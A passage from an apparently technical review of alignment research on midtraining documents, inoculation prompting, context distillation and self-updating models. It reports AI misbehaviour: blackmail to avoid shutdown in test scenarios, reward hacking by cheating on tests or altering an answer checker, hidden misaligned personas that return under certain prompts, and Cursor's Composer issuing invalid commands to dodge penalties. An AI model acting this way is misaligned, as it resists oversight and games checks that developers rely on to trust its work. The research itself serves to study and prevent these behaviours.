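Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. On these, texts about good behaviour still lowered harmful choices from 40% to 6%, but texts about bad behaviour made no difference.

The benefit persisted through fine-tuning on conversations and further training on preferred and rejected answers. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning worked almost as well as including them throughout.

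These were single questions with two possible answers. A model could learn which answer a fictional AI would give without acting the same way in a long task. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

Kutasov and colleagues tested behaviour in longer scenarios. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI behaving well, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. In a scenario where an AI can use blackmail to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about such scenarios. The model learned the constitution less well when the documents were converted into questions and answers. The researchers suspect that models learn facts about the world mainly from documents, and that unfamiliar claims in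 chat data may also teach an assistant to make things up.

After this training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI had a different name. A model can therefore learn what Claude is like without fully applying it to its own behaviour.

### When a few examples contradict the documents

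In the ship experiment, 164 examples favouring profit, out of 8,192, cut the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. A control model, midtrained on unrelated text, fell from 37% to 5% under the same change. The benefit of the charter documents therefore shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. Midtraining on 1 billion tokens instead of 190 million barely helped, raising the charter-trained model's rate after the change from 13% to 17%.

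Bayes' rule offers one explanation. Profit-seeking fits all 8,192 of the altered examples, while the charter fits only 8,028. The examples are no longer ambiguous, so a good learner should favour profit. This is still a serious weakness for developers, because a small, consistent error in the fine-tuning data could make an unintended motive the best fit.

The rule doesn't explain every result. In another mixture, where 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, midtraining lost most of its effect, even though the opposing examples should have roughly cancelled out and left the earlier motive in place. The model may have learned some third rule, since neither motive fitted all the data. The model midtrained on profit-seeking was also harder to change. With 164 examples favouring the charter, it chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

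The conflicting examples also made the charter-trained model sensitive to price. With only ambiguous fine-tuning, it followed the charter at a fairly steady rate, however expensive that was. With the 164 replacements, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in chat, so a developer would have had to test their actual choices at several prices to find this sensitivity.

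The agent test gave a less discouraging result. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with answers that opposed Li and colleagues' spec. Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when it had been trained on the documents, but reached 65% when it hadn't. When 20% of the answers opposed the spec, the model trained on the documents acted harmfully about as often as the original model. Qwen3 didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the answers opposed the spec.

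Li and colleagues' own version of this test had suggested greater resistance. But according to Baines and colleagues, the document-trained model in that version already behaved harmfully about half the time before seeing any opposing examples, so its rate of harmful behavior had little room to rise.

### Rules that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate

A developer can't demonstrate every behaviour a model will need, so documents would be most useful if they could teach the behaviours that the examples leave out. To test whether they can, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. This time every example clearly favoured the charter.

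The models fully learned the five demonstrated rules with or without the charter documents. On the two omitted rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

Some of this improvement came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through particular cases, showing which ship to choose under the charter. When the researchers replaced worked cases of the two omitted rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with ambiguous fine-tuning, they removed worked cases for every rule. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 65% of the time with the full documents, 37% without worked cases and 22% after midtraining on unrelated text. Descriptions alone therefore helped, but less than the full documents did. This difference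 matters most for behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

A test with an invented programming language, "Python 4", showed that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to apply rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. The documents described eight unusual rules, and the examples used four. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four in 75% of test problems that called for them. After 1,024 examples, this fell to 50%. In a model with 12 billion weights, it fell from 48% to 9%. The examples included nothing to indicate that the other four rules were wrong, but a model may learn from the rules' absence that Python 4 code doesn't use them.

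### Whether the effect survives further training

Later training can weaken the effect of the documents even when it doesn't contradict them. In one variant of the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward.

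OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained separate copies on 340 million tokens of either good or bad examples from Tice and colleagues. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

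The copies ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the third copy. All three had similar average scores on tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks that could lead the model to cheat. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have drawn the model's attention to alignment problems, which could have helped it learn good behaviour later.

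Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit could last through reinforcement learning. They trained versions of a small Claude model with and without constitution documents, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents continued to score better on tests of blackmail and similar behaviour, on questions about the constitution and in a broader automated assessment. This reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, so it was an easier test of persistence than OpenAI's.

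Unrelated fine-tuning can also erode the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of the Qwen3 models released by Li and colleagues and trained them further on general questions with answers written by Qwen3 itself. The model that had been trained on the documents lost up to 39% of its improvement on the agent test, while the model that had not been trained on them lost up to 88%. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

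In the same study, alignment fine-tuning on answers written by Claude also lowered Qwen3's score on difficult science questions. Mixing Qwen3's own answers to unrelated questions into the training from the start recovered most of the loss and preserved the improved behaviour. Adding them afterwards restored the score but weakened the improvement in behaviour.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the effect of such training was less persistent in a smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning after training on about 3,000 documents linking AI with compassion for animals, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The documents contained far more relevant text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their format. The advantage had disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

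### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the later training probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples that agreed with the spec, and Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs with rewards for harmless behaviour. OpenAI used mathematics and coding, which did not reinforce what the documents had taught. Baines and colleagues got their weakest results when the fine-tuning examples contradicted the documents.

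The studies also used different kinds of documents. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues explained values and often linked them to the model's own identity. OpenAI used stories and reports about other AI systems facing particular choices. The charter and Python 4 had fairly arbitrary rules, and knowing five of the charter's rules does little to help a model work out the other two. Models might apply an explained value to new cases more easily, as the comparison of specs suggests.

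How closely the tests resemble the training documents also matters. Tice and colleagues built their documents from one of their two sets of test questions, and the other set used the same two-answer format. OpenAI found the expected ranking on those questions but not on tests that looked less like the documents. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Li and colleagues' agent test was also very different from their training data.

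Similar methods can give inconsistent results at different model sizes. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents to link unsafe behaviour to a special token, so that a model would show less of that behaviour when the token was absent. This worked in a model with 120 billion weights but not reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they copied public methods and that leading developers may have better ones.

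No study has yet changed these factors one at a time. Researchers could do so by training some copies of a model on Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents and others on Tice and colleagues' stories. They would then give some copies from each group OpenAI's mathematics and coding training, and the rest reinforcement learning for harmlessness. If both sets of documents lost their effect only after the mathematics and coding training, later training would be the main cause. If the constitution documents kept their effect after either kind of training, their content would matter more.

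## Changing the training prompt to change what the weights learn

In those experiments, training on documents changed a model's weights before it received the examples. A developer can also change what a model learns from the examples by editing only their prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and then uses it without the request. The model usually shows less of the behaviour than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at the same time in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

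### Training on cheats without learning to cheat

Suppose a programming exercise asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and its only test checks that the function returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4. A function that always returns 9 passes the test but fails on almost every other list. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Fine-tuning a model on such answers teaches it to reward hack.

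Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on only cheating answers and added a request to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They then gave the model new exercises without the request and ran its code on the visible test and two hidden ones. The model wrote more correct solutions and fewer cheats than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests, it did better than before fine-tuning. They think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats. Unrelated requests, such as one not to write in C#, were much less effective.

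Tan and colleagues used the method to separate two traits that always occurred together in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included "You always capitalize your responses", it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

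The same researchers greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. According to *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, the method can also be combined with pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI without measurable interference.

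### What the prompt leaves for the weights to learn

The usual explanation is that the request explains the behaviour away. If the prompt already makes a cheating answer likely, the training loss on that answer is low, and gradient descent has little reason to make the model cheat more in general. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the prompt's contribution as a difference in log-probability,

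log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)

where x is the exercise, y the training answer, s the added request and p the probability given by the model before training.

Suppose the model gives the cheating answer a probability p of 0.02 with an ordinary prompt and 0.80 when the prompt includes a request to cheat. The request lowers the loss on that answer, −ln p, from 3.9 to 0.2. If the model is choosing between one cheat and one honest solution, the gradient on the log-odds of cheating is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.98 without the request and 0.20 with it. With the request, the first update therefore pushes the model towards cheating about a fifth as hard, because in-context learning already produces most of the behaviour and leaves less for the weights to learn.

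If this is right, a request should work only if the model connects it with the behaviour. To test this, Tan and colleagues created such connections by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these training prompts was about as effective as an explicit request for Spanish at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The earlier training had changed how the model responded to a prompt, which changed what it learned from later training.

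Requests that elicit more of the behaviour before training should also work better. Wichers and colleagues compared the two across many requests in four settings:

| Training answers | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the given test (Mixtral) | Cheating on tests | 0.57 |
| Maths answers to users whose guesses are always right | Agreeing with wrong guesses | 0.57 |
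| Ratings that are always high when a review mentions ambiance | Rating by ambiance | 0.90 |
| Toxic but persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

A developer can therefore use little compute to screen requests before training, though not perfectly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong guesses, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Requests to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement.

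The result for Qwen 2 7B is harder to explain. None of the requests made it cheat before training, perhaps because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet training with them still reduced how much it learned to cheat. It may have quickly learned to cheat when asked, after which the request was enough to produce the cheating in the remaining examples.

### Losing the wanted behaviour too

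Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for how much of a trait the model will show after training:

T(after, no request) = T(before, no request) + k [T(data) − T(before, with request)]

The bracketed term is the change that training still has to make when the prompt includes the request, and k is the share of it that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training answer is an example of cheating, and the original model cheats 5% of the time without the request and 80% with it. If k is 1, the trained model will cheat 5 + (100 − 80) = 25% of the time without the request.

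The formula also applies to wanted traits, so a request that happens to elicit one will stop the model from learning it. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers and asked for brevity in the training prompt, it learned to be playful but hardly learned to be brief. When they trained it on empathetic, playful answers and asked for playfulness, it learned neither trait, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

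A request can even elicit more of a trait than the data contains. The bracketed term is then negative, and training should reduce the trait. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, a member of one project similarly said that the method works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

### Does any fixed prompt work?

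Another possible explanation is that the model learns the behaviour fully but ties it to the training prompt. Any fixed text could then act as a cue, regardless of its meaning. This would make k in the formula smaller for every trait. Wichers and colleagues found values of k close to 1 with GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests little of this effect. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) extended seven earlier set-ups, using weaker models, and found a much larger effect.

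In several set-ups, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey or Venus, suppressed some traits significantly. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed the trait that the researchers wanted to keep. In one test, they trained a model on playful answers in French, with a prompt that requested playfulness. When the prompt was always worded the same way, the model later showed little of either trait. Using thousands of rewordings instead restored most of the French and made the model only slightly more playful. In most other set-ups, though, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

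Riché and Warncke conclude that tying behaviour to a fixed prompt explains part of the published effect, and that the size of this part varies between set-ups. They also conclude that the meaning of the request matters more when the method works well. They used one random seed per result. Their attempt to repeat the coding experiment was inconclusive, but it raised the possibility that a request that completely describes the training answers leaves the model with almost nothing to learn, and that the model avoids the unwanted behaviour only for that reason.

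### Traits that return

Whichever explanation is right, a model that rarely behaves badly under ordinary prompts may still have learned to do so in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on biographical facts about Hitler, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The facts had a distinctive format, which the researchers also used in the tests. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of the ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time, but restoring the prompt during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the Hitler persona back. A different inoculation prompt gave better protection, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

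In the same study, models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while learning to write insecure code became misaligned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. This is stronger evidence of a hidden trait than misbehaviour under the evil prompt, which a model without the trait might also obey.

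A prompt can bring a trait back even if its wording differs from the training prompt's. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared the activations that different prompts produced just before a model answered. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Across prompts, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how similar the activations were to those from inoculated training examples, and 0.67 with how similar the text was. For a model inoculated against writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. Developers could use activations to look for risky prompts before release, although the study doesn't show that similar activations cause the trait to return.

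The problem remains when the cue is put into midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues linked unsafe behaviour to a special token in documents. They found that merely mentioning quarantine in a prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training. Negated versions of the training prompts also often brought the behaviour back.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an answer it produces under a request to cheat is already fairly likely under that request. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, notes that general permission to misbehave works well in this kind of training, while supervised fine-tuning needs specific requests. A plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning uses cheats the model didn't write, which it is unlikely to produce without a specific request.

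Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this idea with supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer caused misalignment. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in this way. In further tests, misalignment under similar or opposite prompts was higher when the training answers were less probable for the model, as explaining away would predict.

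Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models could solve number puzzles honestly or alter the program that checked their answers. When the training prompt hinted at this loophole, they exploited it almost every time during training, but almost never afterwards when the hint was removed. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite later work by Wong and colleagues as finding only partial protection against reward hacking. They also report that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Success on one loophole is weak evidence that inoculation will work against cheats that a model discovers later in training and that the prompt doesn't cover.

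### Clean examples and words that users can't type

If every training example includes the inoculation prompt, the model never sees how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this with stratified inoculation. They use varied ordinary prompts for a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

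In the main tests, clean examples were 5% of the data, repeated until they made up a quarter of training. Across six combinations of model and traits, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the ordinary prompts also contributed to the improvement. The clean examples need to be chosen carefully, because treating bad examples as clean made the unwanted trait appear much more often. Inoculating good examples by mistake did little harm.

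After stratified inoculation, a user can still elicit the trait by requesting it. To make such requests less effective, the researchers replaced up to half of the training answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which reduced the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

Africa and Holmes try to remove the route by using an invented word as the label. They add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only its vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The token then serves as the whole inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, alongside clean examples. Before release, they delete its vectors, so no text a user types can produce it.

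After stratified inoculation with an English label, typing the label produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time in the informative tests. After inoculation with the invented word, typing the same English label produced them at most 8% of the time. For one Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. With this method, the Qwen and Gemma models kept the wanted trait, but OLMo lost part of it. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

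The unwanted trait is still in the weights. The researchers used the weights to search for a system prompt that would bring it back. In Gemma they recovered much of the trait, in OLMo they recovered about half as much as with an English label, and in Qwen they recovered none. An invented word therefore gives more protection when users can reach the model only through a developer's service than when they can download it.

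### Adding the trait to the activations

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues studied in 2025, replaces the request with a change to the activations. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a vector v that pushes the model towards the unwanted trait:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and α sets the strength. The developer removes the addition after training. Wichers and colleagues describe this as a variant of inoculation prompting, because the model already shows the trait and training therefore puts less pressure on the model to strengthen it.

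Steering can help when a prompt fails to elicit the behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts requesting bad advice or general misalignment often had little effect on models before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refused. It proposes replacing the prompt with a small set of added weights that stay fixed during training. Steering requires access to the activations and a vector for the trait, whereas a developer can add a prompt to any fine-tuning data. In four fine-tuning settings, Aansh Samyani found advantages for each method.

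Bhalla and colleagues tested steering and inoculation prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. In their training data, the preferred answers to 5% of the prompts showed an added trait, such as overconfidence or formality. Both methods substantially reduced the traits, as did subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Removing the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits, which are spread through a whole answer.

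Training prompts and steering may produce similar results through different mechanisms. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B. An earlier version of the work, by Grant and colleagues, concluded that the methods protect a model in distinct ways. A developer who switches from prompts to steering therefore can't assume that the same tests will find what remains of the trait.

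## Moving what was learned in a prompt into the weights

Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to keep a behaviour out of the weights. Developers often want the opposite, for a model to retain what it learned from a prompt after the prompt is removed. A long prompt takes computation every time the model reads it, and it has to fit in the context. Fine-tuning on the same text avoids both problems, but the model often learns less. Gemini, for example, could infer the reversed facts from text in its prompt but not from text it was trained on. Several methods are therefore designed to update the weights so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there.

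### Imitating the prompted model

Context distillation trains a model to produce, without a prompt, the outputs it would produce with the prompt. In the Cleopatra example, one copy of the model, the teacher, reads "xyz is Cleopatra" and then a question about what xyz did for a living. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and learns to give the teacher's answer, "queen", which the teacher inferred from the sentence. Adding a model's in-context inferences to its training data has a similar effect, but distillation also passes on the probabilities the teacher assigned to other answers.

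Early context distillation used one fixed prompt, such as a constitution or a persona, according to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). That paper uses the method to teach a model new facts. The teacher predicts the end of a document after reading the beginning, and the student learns to make the same predictions without seeing the beginning.

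The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two copies' next-token predictions, written KL(P ‖ Q) for distributions P and Q. In the older form of context distillation, the teacher writes the answers and its distribution goes in the place of P. A drawback of training on the teacher's answers, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains, is that the student may later write the start of an answer that the teacher would never have written, and it has had no practice at continuing from there. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead, and they swap the two distributions:

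L = (1/n) Σₜ KL( S(· | x, hₜ) ‖ T(· | c, x, hₜ) )

Here S is the student, T the teacher, c the prompt, x the question, n the length of the answer and hₜ the part of the answer before token t.

The order matters because KL weights each token by its probability under the first distribution. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives 20% to one that the teacher gives 0.1%. With the teacher first, the loss is about 0.22. With the student first, it is about 0.88, so training pushes harder against answers the prompted model would not give. But the student may then settle on one good answer where the teacher would have given several.

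Ye and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a text game in which the player must cross a small grid without falling into holes. They withheld some of the rules. A model with 1.7 billion weights played some games and wrote down general lessons from them. It then succeeded in 6.3% of new games without the lessons and 20.2% with them in its prompt. After distillation, it succeeded without the lessons in its prompt in 22.9% of games with the older method and 26.5% with the newer one. The older method lowered the model's score on an unrelated test of following instructions from 67.3% to 65.1%, while the newer one left it at 67.1%.

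The student practised on extra games during distillation, and the researchers saved a version of it every two steps and reported the one that scored best on the test set. The prompted model had neither advantage, so the results don't show that weights hold the lessons better than a prompt does.

The teacher's weights also need to stay fixed. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a student reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with its own. What goes into the prompt matters too. Giving a model its own earlier solutions to maths problems lowered its accuracy on new problems from 75.1% to 70.5%, while giving it lessons drawn from those solutions raised it to 77.4%.

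### Making one gradient step act like reading

Context distillation needs a separate training run for each prompt. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) looked for starting weights from which a single ordinary gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting that text in the prompt. Earlier work had asked the reverse, whether models learn from prompts by gradient descent.

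Their method adapts MAML. The trial step is one gradient step on the next-token loss of a text c, which turns the starting weights θ into θ′. The outer loop then changes θ to reduce

KL( P_B(· | c, q) ‖ P_θ′(· | q) ) + λ L_LM(θ)

averaged over many texts and questions. P_B is the original model with both the text and the question q in its prompt, and P_θ′ is the updated model with only the question. The last term is a general language-modelling loss that discourages the model from losing its other abilities. No one has to supply correct answers, because the prompted model provides the targets. The researchers also tried training on correct answers, and the results were very close.

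They used Llama 3.2 1B and first fine-tuned it briefly on the format of each task, so that learning the format wouldn't count as a gain. One question was which Scottish city would get a branch of the V&A museum. The original model answered "Edinburgh" both before and after a gradient step on the relevant passage. The meta-trained model also answered "Edinburgh" at first, but gave the correct answer, "Dundee", after one step.

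The table gives accuracy on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and on continuing text from Wikipedia articles. The figures are for the version trained on correct answers.

| Condition | SQuAD | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one step on the text | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Meta-trained model, one step on the text | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| Original model, text in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |

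Meta-training closed 28% of the gap between the gradient step and the prompt on SQuAD, and 58% on Wikipedia text. It also substantially improved answers to reversed facts, though these remained harder than facts stated in the same direction as the question. The researchers checked that the model was learning from the passage by having it take the gradient step on an unrelated one. Its SQuAD accuracy fell to 29.7%, below the 35.2% the original model scored with no passage.

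Zhang and colleagues then restricted the outer loop, meta-training, to a rank-one change to the weights. Accuracy after the gradient step was 59.4% on SQuAD and 37.5% on Wikipedia text, as good as with unrestricted meta-training. A very simple change can therefore make a model better at learning from a gradient step. The step on the passage itself was unrestricted, so the result doesn't show that a single rank-one update can hold a passage's contents.

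A further variant confined both loops to a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA, so there are far fewer numbers to train. SQuAD accuracy rose to 72.0%, versus 45.1% for an adapter without meta-training. The researchers suspect the restriction helped because they had too little data for unrestricted meta-training.

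The learned skill was narrow. After meta-training on Wikipedia text, the model scored 47.8% on SQuAD if it learned the SQuAD format afterwards and 48.0% if it learned the format at the same time. Both scores are within the margin of error of the original model's 47.3%. Learning the SQuAD format also reduced accuracy on Wikipedia text from 37.2% to 34.8%, erasing about 30% of the gain from meta-training.

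The model also did worse when it learned several texts at once. A version meta-trained on single passages scored 57.2% after learning one passage, 46.3% after learning four together and 39.6% after learning 16. With 16 passages, the original model did better, at 42.6%. Meta-training on groups of 16 raised the score on 16 passages to only 46.6%. These results come from a small model with limited meta-training, and Zhang and colleagues expect more varied data to improve transfer.

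It may be hard for the same starting weights to support both general ability and fast adaptation. *Decoupling Generalization and Adaptation in Meta-Learning for Large Language Models* (Vetcha, Xu and Liu, 2026) uses a separate set of weights for each, and reports better results than earlier meta-learning methods on tests of reasoning, medicine and coding.

### Weights that change while the model reads

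Test-time training updates some of a model's weights on the input the model is processing. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use it to replace part of what attention does. Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which becomes slow in long texts. Their network attends only to the latest 8,000 or so tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step to predict those tokens better, so older text can still affect later predictions through the weights.

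The updates change only the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward block that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, an outer loop prepares the starting weights for the updates. In a small demonstration with no attention at all, the updates helped little when the network started from ordinary weights, but with prepared weights it performed almost as well as a network with full attention.

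With 3 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the network predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention, and at the longest length it ran 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the network with full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, and the one with test-time training retrieved it 6% of the time. The second network's attention window covers about 6% of a text that long. At 64,000 tokens the window covers 12.5% of the text, and the network retrieved the key 13% of the time. It therefore seems to have found the key only when the key was within the window, and not because the weight updates had stored it.

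The updated weights are used for one document and then reset to their starting values. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calls these temporary weights "fast weights" and uses them for long prompts that contain the relevant evidence but where the model fails to retain it.

### Models that write their own training data

A self-editing model reads new material and writes the text it will then train on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A program fine-tunes an adapter on the list, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. An outer loop of reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of lists that lead to the best answers.

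Before any of this training, the model answered 32.7% of SQuAD questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%, and adding those it wrote afterwards raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model trained on 200 passages together, SEAL's score fell to 43.8%, probably because updates for different passages interfered with one another.

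Interference also appeared when the passages arrived one at a time. As edits accumulated, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. Zweiger and colleagues hadn't rewarded the model for remembering earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests how much forgetting each proposed edit causes, and rejects or scales down edits that cause too much. SEAL's training time is another obstacle, since evaluating one edit during reinforcement learning takes 30 to 45 seconds.

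A more recent approach lets a model alter its weights more directly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model repaired a deliberately damaged version of itself. Larger models did this better. Repairing known damage is an easier goal to define than deciding which new information to store permanently.

### Generating an update from a document

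Another approach does without gradient steps when a new document arrives. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), it reads a document c and produces an adapter in a single pass:

θ_c = θ + H(c)

The outer loop trains the hypernetwork H on a very large number of documents to make the adapted model θ_c, without the document, match the base model θ with the document in its prompt. This is context distillation again, but the training happens once for all documents.

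Low-rank adapters make the approach practical because they are much smaller than the matrices they modify. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, whereas a rank-eight adapter for it has 65,536. The hypernetwork in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) gets its information about the document from the base model's activations. *Internalizer* (2026) works similarly and shares most of the hypernetwork between base models, so developers can move it to a new base model with little compute.

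The base model's weights never change, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Forgetting becomes a problem when someone wants to combine documents. Keeping a separate adapter for each document takes more storage as documents are added, and merging the adapters can lose information. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated adapters with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned adapters for different documents pointed in almost unrelated directions, while generated ones were much more alike and concentrated their effect in fewer directions. Combining the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors and turning the result into a single adapter worked better than averaging finished adapters. That adapter stays the same size however many documents go into it, which limits how much it can keep.

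### What released products do

At least one widely used product does retrain its models on how people use them. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the company updates the model by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth showing when

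0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor does the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release new weights as often as every five hours, after running a set of tests. In a comparison on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. But Composer also learned to cheat. The company had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. The researchers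 noticed both habits and changed the reward.

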